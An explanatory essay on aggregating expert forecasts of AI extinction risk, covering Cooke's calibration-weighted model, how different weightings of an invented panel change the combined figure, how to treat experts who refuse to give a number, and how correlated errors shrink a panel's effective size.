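The calibration score, C, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The organisers calculate it by comparing 2ND, where N is the number of questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

On a test of 20 questions, an expert should be surprised about twice, once by a true value below their lowest figure and once by one above their highest. An expert with exactly that record, and with the other 18 true values split evenly around their middle figures, gets a calibration score of 1. Overconfidence lowers the score sharply, to 0.10 with six surprises (three in each direction) and to about 0.00014 with ten.

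An expert could avoid many surprises by giving enormous ranges that tell nobody anything. Cooke therefore also calculates an information score, K, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the whole span of plausible values. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

w ∝ C × K, if C is above a minimum; otherwise w = 0

The organisers rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to combine the experts' answers to the questions they want answered. Fame, job titles and eloquence don't affect the weights. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used the method to assess the danger from the Soufrière Hills volcano, which began erupting in 1995. They could write good test questions because people had measured many past eruptions.

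There are no comparable cases on which to test forecasts of human extinction. Comparing an expert who says 3% with a superforecaster who says 0.38% would take about 100 similar risks, and a single extinction would make the test impossible to finish. If none of the 100 caused extinction, the 3% forecast would start to look too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if 3% were right and a 68% chance if 0.38% were right.

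Accuracy on short-run questions, such as next year's scores on AI tests, is a poor substitute for accuracy about extinction when weighting experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found almost no relationship between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Such weights could also be unfair, because a virologist might do badly on questions about programming tests and still be the panel's best judge of whether a virus could reach everyone.

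Cooke's model would be more useful for parts of the problem than for the whole. The panel could test virologists on past outbreaks and AI researchers on past progress in AI, then weight each group only on its own subject. This wouldn't help with the question of what a system far more capable than people would do, because nobody has a track record on it.

### An invented panel

Suppose the academics on a panel put the risk at 5%, independent safety researchers at 30% and superforecasters at 0.4%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is (5 + 30 + 0.4)/3 = 11.8%. The same estimates expressed as odds are about 0.0526, 0.4286 and 0.0040. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.0449, which corresponds to a probability of 4.3%.

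Now suppose the chair trusts academic standing and gives the academics 70% of the weight, the independent researchers 10% and the superforecasters 20%:

0.7 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 6.6%

Another chair thinks independent researchers know the subject best and exchanges the first two weights. The average becomes 21.6%.

| Weights: academics, independent researchers, superforecasters | Weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
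|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.8% | 4.3% |
| 70%, 10%, 20% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

The panel's average ranges from 3.7% to 21.6% depending on how its members are weighted, even though none of them has changed their mind or learned anything new about AI. A government that would halt AI development if the risk were above 10% would halt it based on the second chair's average but not the first's, so the choice of whose opinion deserves weight can determine policy.

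The independent researchers' estimate, divided by three, supplies 10 of the 11.8 percentage points in the equal average. The superforecasters' estimate barely affects it. If that estimate were 0.004% instead of 0.4%, the equal average would fall only to 11.7%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.3% to 1.0%.

The odds method has one clear advantage. If a new experiment doubles everyone's odds, the panel gets 8.2% whether its members update before or after combining their estimates. With averages the order matters, since updating the combined 11.8% gives 21.1% but averaging the members' updated estimates gives 18.8%. Still, this consistency can't make up for a bad estimate, and the odds method gives a very low guess a lot of influence, whether or not anyone thought hard about it.

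Giving every expert an equal say still weights each group by its size, so whoever invites the panel sets the weights without stating them. If this panel had 30 academics, five independent researchers and five superforecasters, the average would be about 7.5%.

A panel can at least fix its method and weights before anyone gives a number, so that nobody can adjust them to get a preferred result. It should also publish each group's estimate, because a minister who sees only an average of 11.8% can't tell that the groups disagree profoundly, with estimates of 5%, 30% and 0.4%.

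### Experts who won't give a number

Suppose critics who share Gebru's view that the forecasts have no basis join the invented panel as a fourth group, but decline to give a probability. If each group was meant to have a quarter of the weight, the panel has to split the critics' quarter among the other three, and the average is still 11.8%. The critics have no effect on the geometric mean of odds either, and Cooke's model has no answers from them to score.

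Recording the refusal as 0% would be worse. It would lower the average and make the geometric mean of odds exactly zero, because that mean multiplies the odds together. The panel's combined estimate would then be that extinction is impossible, even though the members who refused had said that nobody can know.

A more honest approach is to publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them beside the combined figure. The panel can also show how much the missing answers could change the average. If the critics carry a quarter of the weight and their answers could be anything from 0% to 100%, the average could be anywhere from 8.9% to 33.9%. Few people would find that range useful, but it shows how much uncertainty the panel leaves out when it reports 11.8%.

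Critics can do other work on the panel. Before the forecasters give their final numbers, critics could check whether the question is clear and look for mistakes in the reasoning, as titotal did with *AI 2027*. The forecasters would have to answer in writing and could then revise their estimates. This would let critics affect the result without endorsing the exercise. The panel could also ask critics about policies, because someone who rejects every P(doom) may still want companies to test their systems before selling them.

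Dwyer refused in New York for a different reason. She argued that any of the figures she mentioned would be too high, not that forecasting is impossible. She has a point when the decision is whether to train a model that people may not be able to control, since 1% and 20% lead to the same answer. But she also said that OpenAI shouldn't train models unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can control them. Menin could have asked what chance of failure that standard allows, and what evidence shows that OpenAI's current models meet it. Dwyer would have found it harder to say that those numbers don't matter.

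### A hundred experts who think alike

Large panels look impressive, and if experts' errors were independent they would deserve to, because most of the errors would cancel out in the average. Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same people tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those. A standard formula gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

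effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n experts with unrelated errors has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r.

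If the errors of 100 experts correlate at 0.3, their effective number is 100/30.7, so they are equivalent to about three independent experts. Adding 900 more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Ten experts whose errors correlate at only 0.05 are equivalent to about seven independent experts, more than twice the effective number of the original hundred.

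A panel is therefore more informative if its members come from groups that have little to do with one another. If errors correlate at 0.5 within a group and 0.1 between groups, twenty people from one group provide as much information as 1.9 independent experts, while ten from each of two groups provide as much as 3.1. This is a better reason than fairness for putting academics, independent researchers and company staff on the same panel.

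The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, which isn't true of any real panel. Nobody can measure r for forecasts of extinction, because nobody knows the errors. Agreement doesn't reveal r either, since experts may agree because they are right. There is some evidence from short-run questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where superforecasters and AI experts were both too cautious on all four questions about AI test results, which suggests that their errors were correlated.

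Overlapping membership is easier to see. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members of the panel. If the two documents reach the same conclusion, some of the agreement comes from the same people contributing to both.

### Questions to ask about a named expert

Most readers will see a single person captioned "AI expert" on television rather than run a panel. It helps to ask first whether that person is estimating the risk, criticising someone else's estimate or saying what a government or company should do. Coxon did the first and third in New York, when he said that humanity would probably lose control and that companies should slow down. A viewer can agree that companies should slow down without accepting his estimate of the risk.

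The next thing to find out is what work the person has done on that particular question. Graham, for example, is worth hearing on what his team's tests of Anthropic's models found. "Twenty years in AI" is too vague a credential to be much use.

Some experts also have a forecasting record. Kokotajlo told senators that he gives about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Progress in 2025 was slower than he and his co-authors predicted in *AI 2027*, so it is reasonable to expect automation somewhat later than he does.

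Experts can have an interest in raising alarm as well as in playing down risk, and both are worth checking. Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares to be able to criticise the company, but he now runs a nonprofit known for its alarming forecasts. Bengio's nonprofit works on making AI safe, so public concern about AI probably helps it attract money. These interests don't refute anything either man says, but they can help a reader decide which claims to check first and whether to look for someone with no stake in the answer.

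Finally, a reader can ask whether the experts formed their opinions independently. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate and to the New York City Council within a week, and he wrote *AI 2027* with several colleagues, including Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander. If a reader finds from his testimony and from posts by Lifland and Alexander that all three expect powerful AI soon, their views count as one forecast.
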